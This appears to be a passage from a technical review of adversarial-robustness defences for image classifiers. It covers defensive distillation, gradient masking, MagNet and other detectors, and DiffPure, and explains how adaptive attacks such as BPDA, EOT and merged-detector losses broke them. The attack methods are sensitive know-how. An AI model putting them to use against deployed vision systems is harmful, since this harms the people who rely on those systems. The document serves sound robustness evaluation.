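At a distillation temperature of 20, clean accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. It changed by less than 1.4 points at every temperature tested.

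The network in the T = 1 row also learned from soft labels, yet it was about as easy to attack as an undefended one, so the protection came from the temperature.

### Why the gradient disappears

To produce confident probabilities at T = 100, a network has to learn logits about 100 times larger than usual. Suppose the second network gives the image above logits of 400, 100 and 0. During training, the softmax divides them by 100 and gets the familiar 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. In use, the division no longer happens:

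| Network in use | Logits | "7" | "1" | "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Distilled | 400, 100, 0 | almost exactly 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |

The gradient of the usual loss with respect to each logit is the probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the ordinary network, this gives −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. For the distilled network, all three values are so small that they round to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic commonly used in neural networks. The gradient with respect to the pixels is then zero too, so PGD fails.

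The network is no harder to fool, though. Its logits are 100 times larger, but they also respond about 100 times as strongly to each pixel, so roughly the same change to the image still raises the logit for "1" above the logit for "7".

Papernot and colleagues noticed the tiny gradients and took them as evidence of a smoother network. The distilled network's average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. They also derived that a network's sensitivity to its input falls as T rises, but the derivation assumes fixed logits, and training doesn't keep them fixed. They wrote that it was "not clear" how an attacker could use knowledge of the defence.

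### How the defence failed

In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed how to break the defence, mainly by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before computing the gradient. With two other small changes to the original attack, this produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average.

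Their next attack avoided the softmax altogether. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for a small change to the image that also reduces

(largest logit of any other class) − (logit of the target class)

In the example, with "1" as the target, this difference is 400 − 100 = 300. It never passes through the softmax, so its gradient doesn't round to zero. The attack succeeded on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, against networks distilled at T = 100. The table gives the average change it needed for a randomly chosen target class:

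| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| l2 distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| l-infinity distance | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no robustness. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the l2 and l-infinity changes needed to fool the network nearly doubled. However, the l-infinity change was still only 0.023, or about six brightness steps, which is less than the usual attack budget of eight. On MNIST, the training temperature had no effect on the size of the change needed (a correlation of −0.05), although the older attack had failed more often as the temperature rose.

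Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples that an ordinary MNIST network misclassified with high confidence, then tried them on the distilled network. When the required confidence margin was large enough, practically all of them worked. The margin had to be twice as large as for transfer between two ordinary networks, so distillation did make transfer a little harder. This is probably the clearest evidence that the adversarial examples already existed and that the defence had only hidden the gradients used to find them. Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work again.

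Defensive distillation therefore needs no attack samples, requires retraining, loses at most about half a point of accuracy at T = 20, and does not withstand an adaptive attacker. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original and proposed a variant that also needs no attack samples. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still repeats the old figures, a drop from 95% to under 0.5%, in its entry on the defence and does not mention there that the defence was broken.

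### Gradient masking and two ways around it

Distillation is an example of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways in which a defence can mask gradients by design:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or causes numerical errors. Distillation's vanished gradients arguably belong here.
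- Stochastic gradients differ from run to run, because the defence changes the input or the network at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as running a generative model many times to clean an image. (DiffPure, a later defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, raises the same difficulty.)

Their tool for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A value of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and so does 0.341, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. But 0.36 becomes 0.4, so over larger changes the output does follow the input. The attacker therefore runs the image through the real rounding step to get the classifier's answer, but treats that step as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. For a cleaning step g and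 a classifier f:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point g(x)

The gradient from BPDA is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. If the defence's step doesn't roughly preserve its input, the attacker has to find another smooth function that resembles it. The attacker uses the replacement function only to calculate the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the classifier's answer, the attack became much weaker or failed completely. Tramèr and colleagues add that BPDA isn't a general-purpose tool, because the defence's step has to be almost smooth already.

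Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If a defence randomly resizes each image, a gradient computed for one size shows how to fool the classifier at that size, and the next random draw may undo the attack. The attacker instead averages the gradient over n random draws at every step:

average gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σ gradient of f(tᵢ(x))

Here tᵢ is the i-th random transformation. Just ten draws per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off neurons at random.

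When a defence makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to avoid backpropagating through the long computation, or can search only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these tools on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They took all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee and kept to the perturbation budget in each paper. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients:

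| Defence | How it works | Images | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | 0% |
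| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST | 55% |

They count the first six as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partially circumvented. Defense-GAN's 55% isn't very reassuring, because adversarial examples exist among the images its generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would pass these on unchanged, and the real one resists some attacks only because its replacement step is imprecise.

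The original evaluations had reported much higher accuracy. "PixelDefend" reported 46% at the same budget. The random resizing paper measured 32.8% under its strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy of random resizing to 0%, even when an attack had to fool the classifier ten times out of ten to count as successful.

The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and neither showed signs of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy under attack. Cascade adversarial training kept only 15% at half the perturbation budget, but this was only slightly below the accuracy originally reported.

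### Thirteen more defences in 2020

The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues got past two years later came from ICLR and two other leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and each illustrates a different idea. Twelve of the thirteen groups of authors replied and confirmed the results. These are some of them for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 except for ensemble diversity (0.01):

| Defence | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
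|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

The last three defences kept a fair amount of accuracy, but all three used networks with some form of adversarial training, which probably explains most of that accuracy. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others and averages the answers, was 1.4 points more accurate than the same network without it.

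K-winners-take-all, a defence by Xiao and colleagues, is designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the loss jumps up and down with tiny changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points near the image. AutoAttack, a varied set of standard attacks, had reduced the defence's accuracy only to 18.50%, leaving much of its apparent robustness in place.

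Some evaluations overstated robustness because the attack was too weak, not because the defence masked gradients. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, used only ten steps of PGD. Larger steps and 250 iterations reduced accuracy to 10%, and repeated runs with a second attack reduced it to zero.

Adding a masking defence to adversarial training can also make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy against Athalye and colleagues' attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 32%, while adversarial training alone gives the same network over 40%. In both cases, masking weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak attack samples.

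### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, which has strictly more information.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.
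- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.

Two of these signs were visible in the original papers. Adversarial examples transferred from another network had cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack left it at 80%. The error-correcting defence seemed to keep nearly 40% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could beat chance, which is 10% for ten classes. The defence's original paper had treated the same results as evidence against masking because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

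An evaluator can also check the logits for signs of gradient masking. One of the thirteen defences replaced the usual training loss, and its largest logit was typically near 0 while the others were near −200. This reminded Tramèr and colleagues of distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant, which can't change the classifier's answers, lowered its accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. That shouldn't happen if the gradients are sound. An attack designed for the new loss then brought accuracy below 0.5%.

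A defence can show none of these signs and still fail. *The Odds Are Odd* proposed a detector that adds noise to an input and checks how much the logits change, and reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warnings in that evaluation. Their attack imitated the logits of an ordinary image from another class and averaged over the noise, and it fooled the classifier every time without triggering the detector.

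## MagNet and other detectors of attacked inputs

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to recognise attacked inputs so that the system can reject them. This looks easier than classifying them correctly, since the detector only has to detect that something is wrong with an image, not identify what it originally showed. One such defence, *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), seemed to do well on all four criteria. It needs no attack samples, doesn't modify the classifier and reduces accuracy only slightly, and Meng and Chen argued that it withstands an attacker who knows almost everything about it.

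### How MagNet works

MagNet relies on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. The defender trains them only on ordinary images, so they learn what these images have in common and should copy similar images well and unusual ones badly. Meng and Chen expected adversarial examples to count as unusual, even when they look normal to a person.

A new image x goes through two stages:

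1. The detector computes the reconstruction error, ‖x − AE(x)‖, where AE(x) is the autoencoder's copy of the image. If the error is above a threshold, MagNet rejects the image. The defender sets the threshold using clean images, for example so that at most 0.1% of them raise an alarm.
2. If the image passes, the reformer replaces it with the autoencoder's copy, and the classifier labels the copy. Ideally, the copying removes any small adversarial change.

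Large changes should be easy to detect and small ones easy to remove, so the two stages complement each other.

For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for the image with those for its copy. The two sets should be almost the same if the image is clean. A confident classifier may give nearly 100% to the same class both times, which hides any difference, so these detectors first divide the logits by a temperature of 10 or 40. They need the classifier's output probabilities but no access to its internals.

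Meng and Chen tested MagNet on ten attacks that it had not encountered in training. They counted an attacked image as handled correctly if MagNet either rejected it or classified it correctly:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without MagNet | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| Clean accuracy with MagNet | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| Handled correctly, worst of ten attacks | 92.0% | 76.3% |
| Handled correctly, best of ten attacks | 100% | 100% |

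Six of the ten MNIST attacks were so weak that the undefended classifier still got 72% to 97% of the images right. More importantly, all ten attacks targeted only the classifier, not MagNet.

When Meng and Chen attacked the reformer and classifier together, with full knowledge of both, accuracy fell to zero. They thought white-box robustness was unattainable and proposed a "graybox" setting, in which the attacker knows the design, the training data and the training procedure but not the autoencoders' weights. They trained eight autoencoders, adding a loss term to make them differ, and had MagNet pick one at random as its reformer.

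An adversarial example made for one autoencoder failed more than 90% of the time against any other. When the autoencoder was chosen at random, accuracy was about 81%, roughly what one would expect if the attacker guesses the right one time in eight (7/8 × 92.5% ≈ 81%). However, this attacker had prepared for only one autoencoder.

### The attack on MagNet

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked the defence in its own grey-box setting. They trained 32 autoencoders themselves and searched for an altered image that would work against all of them at once. The search minimises a single number:

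(l2 size of the change)² + c · Σⱼ (classifier loss after reformer j) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ − τⱼ, 0)

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the classifier more strongly favours the attacker's chosen label for the reformed image. In the third, Dⱼ is the error that detector j measures and τⱼ is its threshold, so a detector adds nothing to the sum until it would raise an alarm. The attack program chooses the constants c and d by trying different values. Gradient descent on this sum shrinks the change, fools the classifier and avoids the detectors at the same time.

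Carlini and Wagner also set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, while the real ones rejected only 0.1%, so an image that passed the stricter detectors was likely to pass the real ones.

The attack produced the chosen wrong label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The average l2 change grew from 1.64 on the undefended classifier to 2.25 on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, which is below the common budget of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild the CIFAR-10 version from its description because the published code didn't include it. A small difference between the two versions is unlikely to explain such a high success rate.

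*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that MagNet also fails against attackers who don't know it is there, if they keep the l1 norm of their changes small. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values.

### Learning from attacks or from clean data

Many other detectors learn from attack samples. The defender attacks the classifier, collects the adversarial examples and trains a second network to tell them from ordinary images. Meng and Chen objected that this makes the detector depend on the attacks the defender chose. In one early example, a detector trained on slight changes flagged many clean images, while one trained on large changes missed slight ones.

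A detector trained only on clean images avoids this problem, but it relies on attacks looking unusual on whatever it measures. Recent tests suggest that both kinds can detect new attacks fairly well, provided the attacks aren't designed to evade the detector.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records which parts of a network are active for each image and how they are connected, then trains a detector on these records for clean and attacked images. After training on white-box attacks only, the detector was 98.33% accurate on each of three black-box attacks. When trained on black-box attacks and tested on white-box ones, it was 96.67% to 100% accurate. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255, and the steps between the reported percentages suggest only about 60 test images per attack. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that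 they tried no adaptive attacks.

KoALA (Li and Shoukry, 2025) uses only clean images. It compares an image's internal features with the average features of each class in two ways, one sensitive to small changes in many features and the other to large changes in a few. If the two comparisons give different classes, KoALA rejects the image. Li and Shoukry prove that, under certain conditions, no attack of limited size can fool both comparisons.

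On the CIFAR-10 images that met these conditions, KoALA caught every PGD attack at a budget of 2/255. Over the whole test set, an extended version caught 69% to 74% of attacks, depending on the attack type, with a clean accuracy of 87.00%. The defender has to fine-tune the protected model on clean images and replace its last layer. The main experiments use standard attacks, so they provide little evidence of how KoALA would perform against an attacker who targets the detector.

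In the same comparison, MagNet detected 72% of attacks by Carlini and Wagner's method, 55% by the fast gradient sign method and none by PGD. These figures aren't directly comparable with Meng and Chen's, which also count images repaired by the reformer as successes. Still, MagNet's results here suggest that learning from clean data doesn't make a detector equally good against every attack.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

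Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered three levels of attacker knowledge:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | The classifier, but not that there is a detector | Six of ten detectors much less effective than believed |
| Limited-knowledge | The type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its weights or exact training data | All ten broken |
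| Perfect-knowledge | The classifier and the detector, including their weights | All ten broken |

Carlini and Wagner needed no new attack for the limited-knowledge attacker if the zero-knowledge attack had already worked. Otherwise, they trained a copy of the detector on different data and attacked the copy. The resulting adversarial examples usually fooled the original detector too.

The six failures against an attacker unaware of the detector occurred mainly because the attack was stronger than those the detectors' inventors had used. One detector, which uses the outputs of the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

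Another detector looked for unusual patterns of pixel values. It worked on MNIST only because the digits have black borders, where the attacks left faint grey marks. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two added a worthwhile amount only on simple datasets. To attack a detector that is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one network with eleven classes, the usual ten plus "attack". The ten ordinary logits stay the same, and the eleventh is

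"attack" logit = (detector score + 1) × largest ordinary logit

The detector score is positive when the detector would raise an alarm. The merged network's "attack" logit is the classifier's largest logit multiplied by one plus this score. Suppose the largest logit is 5, for "dog". If the detector score is 0.4, the "attack" logit is 1.4 × 5 = 7, so the merged network outputs "attack". If the score is −0.2, the "attack" logit is 4 and the output is "dog". An attacker who gets "dog" for a picture of a cat has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. Any standard attack on a classifier can be used to search for such a picture. Against one MNIST detector trained on attack samples, this worked every time, with an average l2 change of 2.31 instead of 2.05.

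The attacker still has to choose the loss carefully. One detector runs the classifier many times with random neurons switched off and flags images whose answers vary. It still caught 60% of the attacks made using the merged network, because its score comes from probabilities rather than logits, which made the attacker's search unstable.

Carlini and Wagner then looked for images that many of these randomly thinned networks would all give the same wrong label. The networks' outputs for such an image hardly vary, so the detector does not flag it, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The attack needed an average l2 change of 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times as large as without the detector. This is more than twice the common budget of 0.5, so an attacker with that budget would probably have failed quite often, although Carlini and Wagner call the change imperceptible. They considered this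 detector the only one of the ten that was not completely broken.

### Why a robust detector would be a breakthrough

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier for changes half as large, without more training data. This is a reason to doubt that researchers just needed to find the right detector.

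The proof is short. A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. The distance can be l2, l-infinity or any other proper metric. From such a detector, one can build a classifier that always gives an answer:

1. Run the detector on the image x̂, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
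2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The detector accepts no image within ε of x that it mislabels, so if it accepts x̂, the label is correct. If it rejects x̂, the search will always find an accepted image within ε/2 of x̂, because x is one. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also correct. The classifier therefore returns the correct label in both cases.

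The theorem can be used to check claims about a detector against what is known about classifiers. For example, Miller and colleagues reported results in 2019 for a CIFAR-10 detector under l2 attacks of size 2.9. Tramèr subtracted the false positives, the missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100%, which left a robust accuracy of at least 75%. If that figure were right, the theorem would imply that a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45 exists, but the best known classifier had only 30%. Either Miller and colleagues had made a large, unreported advance in robust classification, or their attacks were too weak.

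Tramèr checked 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied a classifier far better than the best one known. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks. The claims for one MNIST detector covered l2 changes of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker with that budget can usually replace the image with another digit.

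A detector can pass this check and still fail against an adaptive attack. The results reported for the noise-based detector in *The Odds Are Odd* implied a classifier with 66% robust accuracy at 4/255. This was plausible because researchers had already achieved 79%, but an adaptive attack had by then defeated the detector completely.

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detectors are impossible. The search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network, so nobody could run the resulting classifier. If robust classification is difficult mainly because it takes too much computation, a practical detector might exist without a practical classifier. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classification more than a lack of computation does.

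Detection may also be easier at a given distance. Among defences with mathematical guarantees, one detector reached 37% robust accuracy at 8/255 and one classifier reached 39% at 4/255, which closely matches the factor of two in the theorem. The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches, such as stickers, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a proper metric and the two distances can't be added. It also doesn't cover detectors that judge many images together, or those that only have to stop attackers who don't know about them.

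### Recent detectors and adaptive attacks

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the classifier fixed and trains a copy of it, the verifier, on attack samples. Each sample is made with seven PGD steps aimed at fooling both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier's probability for the classifier's answer is below a threshold, which is set so that about 5% of clean images are rejected.

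Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked the classifier and verifier together. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the verifier:

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images wrongly rejected | 5.6% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| PGD, l-infinity 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| AutoAttack with refinement, l-infinity 8/255 | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
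| Carlini and Wagner's method, l2 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Four older types of detector let through 97% to 100% of PGD attacks designed to evade them, so the verifier is a clear improvement. It did equally well against AutoAttack, which was not part of its training, but was nearly useless against l2 attacks on the two sets of small images. The budget for those l2 attacks was six times the one commonly used for CIFAR-10. The same budget probably has less effect on STL-10 because it is spread over many more pixels.

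The verifier's results pass Tramèr's check. Subtracting the missed attacks, the false positives and the classifier's 7.0% ordinary error from 100% leaves about 30% for CIFAR-10, far below what robust classifiers achieve at half the distance. But the verifier doesn't clearly beat plain adversarial training. It stops about 43% of successful attacks, while Mądry and colleagues' network correctly classifies 44% of attacked images at the same budget, without rejecting any. Clean accuracy is similar, at 87.1% for their network and at least 87.4% for the classifier with the verifier, if rejections count as errors. The verifier's main advantage is that it leaves the original classifier unchanged. Most of its protection comes from its own adversarial training, without which 99.8% of attacks got through.

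*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) needs no attack samples and leaves the classifier unchanged. It compares a whole batch of incoming images with a stored set of clean ones, checking whether they differ in how widely the classifier's internal features are spread and how those features react to random noise. To set the threshold, it repeatedly mixes the two sets, splits them at random and measures the difference again. This guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% for clean batches that come from the same source as the stored images.

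The adaptive attack was a version of PGD designed to also reduce the measured difference, with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. USAD detected 82% of attacked batches of 10 images, 99.8% of batches of 20 and all batches of 30 or more. Both measurements seem necessary, because with only the spread of the features, detection in batches of 10 fell from 100% under ordinary PGD to 19% under an attack aimed at that measurement.

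These batches contained only adversarial examples, but an attacker can mix in ordinary images. Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on batches of 50 images using ordinary PGD. It detected 90% of batches when 60% of the images were clean, but only 35% when 80% were clean. An alarm doesn't identify which images were attacked, and a harmless change in the incoming images can set it off. USAD is therefore better suited to detecting a sustained attack than to stopping a single adversarial example.

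## DiffPure, which cleans inputs with a diffusion model

Input purification tries to turn an attacked image back into an ordinary one before it reaches the classifier, whereas a detector can only reject the image. MagNet's reformer purifies images with an autoencoder.

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) purifies images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator in a GAN turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image G(z), and the defender trains it on clean images only. To purify an image x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², using gradient descent from several random starting points. The classifier then labels G(z) instead of x. A well-trained generator can reproduce a normal handwritten 7, but it should be unable to reproduce an attacker's small changes to one.

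Defense-GAN needs no attack samples and works in front of any classifier without changing it. Samangouei and colleagues also considered it an advantage that the search would make gradient-based attacks difficult. This is gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues soon cut the defence's accuracy on MNIST to 55%. Better generative models have since made purification more effective but its gradients even harder to compute.

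### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from images. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often over about 1,000 steps. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses only the last part of this process:

1. DiffPure adds random noise to the incoming image, up to a chosen point t*, where 0 means no noise and 1 means nothing but noise.
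2. It runs the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0, removing the noise step by step. Each step also adds a little fresh noise.
3. The classifier labels the result.

The first step follows the formula

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. With the usual settings, t* = 0.1 gives an α of about 0.90, which multiplies the image's values by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models normally store pixel values between −1 and 1, so an attack of 8/255 is a change of 0.063 on that scale. The noise is about five times as large and mostly hides the attack, but the overall shape of a dog or a lorry is still visible.

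Nie and colleagues proved that more noise makes clean and attacked images statistically closer, but it also destroys detail that the classifier needs. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40%. Those robust accuracies were measured with BPDA, which turned out to be a weak attack on DiffPure. Using a stronger attack, Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that robust accuracy rose until t* reached about 0.2 and then fell, while clean accuracy fell throughout.

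### The original results

Nie and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full test sets and robust accuracy on 512 random images, using AutoAttack with gradients averaged over 20 random runs:

| Images and classifier | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | l-infinity 8/255 | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | l2 0.5 | 91.03% | 78.58% |
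| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | l-infinity 4/255 | 67.79% | 40.93% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | l-infinity 4/255 | 73.63% | 43.18% |

DiffPure's 70.64% was 5.4 points higher than the score of the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. Its clean accuracy at this setting was about 5.8 points below that of RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10 (94.78%). On ImageNet, the loss was roughly eight points compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, which usually reaches about 76%.

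DiffPure needs no attack samples, only a diffusion model trained on the kind of images the classifier handles. Public ones exist for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Choosing t*, which sets how much noise is added, is harder without attack samples because a defender can't tell from clean images alone how much noise is enough to remove an attack. DiffPure doesn't change the classifier, so it also suits rented models.

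Because DiffPure isn't built around a particular attack, it also seemed to handle unfamiliar ones well. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks kept 49.0% accuracy against them, but only 19.2% against l2 attacks with a budget of 1 and 4.8% against attacks that slightly bend the image. With DiffPure, accuracy against the same three attacks was 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%.

DiffPure's main drawback is that it is slow. On an Nvidia V100 graphics card, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it, 190 times as long. An ImageNet image took 0.062 seconds without it and 17.14 seconds with it. Nie and colleagues accepted that this ruled out real-time use, but expected faster sampling methods to help.

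### Computing the gradient properly

To compute the gradient, an attacker has to backpropagate through about 100 denoising steps. The standard method stores the intermediate results of every step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs very little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of a numerical solver.

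Lee and Kim avoided the solver by computing the gradient directly through a shortened version of the diffusion process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the attack on the full defence. They ran 200 PGD steps, averaged each gradient over 20 random runs, and repeated the test five times on 512 CIFAR-10 images. DiffPure's robust accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same kind of attack used adjoint gradients and 81.45% with BPDA. AutoAttack, the standard benchmark attack, left it at 63.60%, so it was also too weak.

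On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, Lee and Kim measured 38.71%, only about two points below the original result. They used just 20 PGD steps on these larger images, which may partly explain the small drop.

They also tested GDMP, a variant that steers the denoising towards the original input to keep more of its content. More of the attack seemed to survive when the output resembled the input more closely. Without steering, clean accuracy was 87.70% and robust accuracy 38.44%. With the stronger of two kinds of steering, clean accuracy rose to 93.75% and robust accuracy fell to 6.88%. Under BPDA, robustness had been almost the same with and without this steering.

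*ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, re-tested DiffPure with full gradients and got 45.83%. It compares this with earlier estimates of 71.29% from the original paper and 51.13% from Lee and Kim, both for a larger network. With 512 images, chance alone can shift such figures by about four points either way, so the two re-evaluations don't differ by much.

### One try or many

Each of these tests purified the attacked image once, or a few times and averaged the results. But DiffPure draws new noise every time, so the same image can pass once and fail the next time. Suppose an attacked image has a 10% chance of being misclassified on each run. It counts as robust 90% of the time in a test with one run, but the chance that the classifier gets it right ten times in a row is only 0.9^10, or about 35%. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that a single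 run understates the risk from attackers who can submit the same image again.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) changed both how gradients were calculated and how results were counted. They found errors in earlier memory-saving programs, which store only the partly cleaned images and recompute the rest. One likely error was a rounding difference that made the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. Their corrected program also made it practical to average over more random runs.

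DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.05% with corrected gradients and a single run, close to Lee and Kim's estimate, though the attack used only ten steps instead of 200. Accuracy was much lower when the attack was allowed repeated tries. It was 30.86% when Kassis and colleagues purified each finished adversarial example 20 times and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 results was misclassified. It fell to 17.19% when they made ten tries at every attack step, for up to 100 steps. They used 256 CIFAR-10 images for these tests.

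The last rule somewhat favours the attacker, who can try up to 1,000 times and needs the defence to fail only once. It fits a spam filter, which anyone can test repeatedly, better than a login system that locks people out after a few failures.

A defender can respond by purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote. In the example above, a vote over ten runs would almost always give the right answer. With voting, DiffPure had 39.45% robust accuracy and 91.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a WideResNet-50-2 and eight runs, its robust accuracy was 29.69%, compared with 12.11% when a single wrong run counted as a failure. Ten runs take about ten times the computation, or well over a minute and a half per image on one V100 at the original speed.

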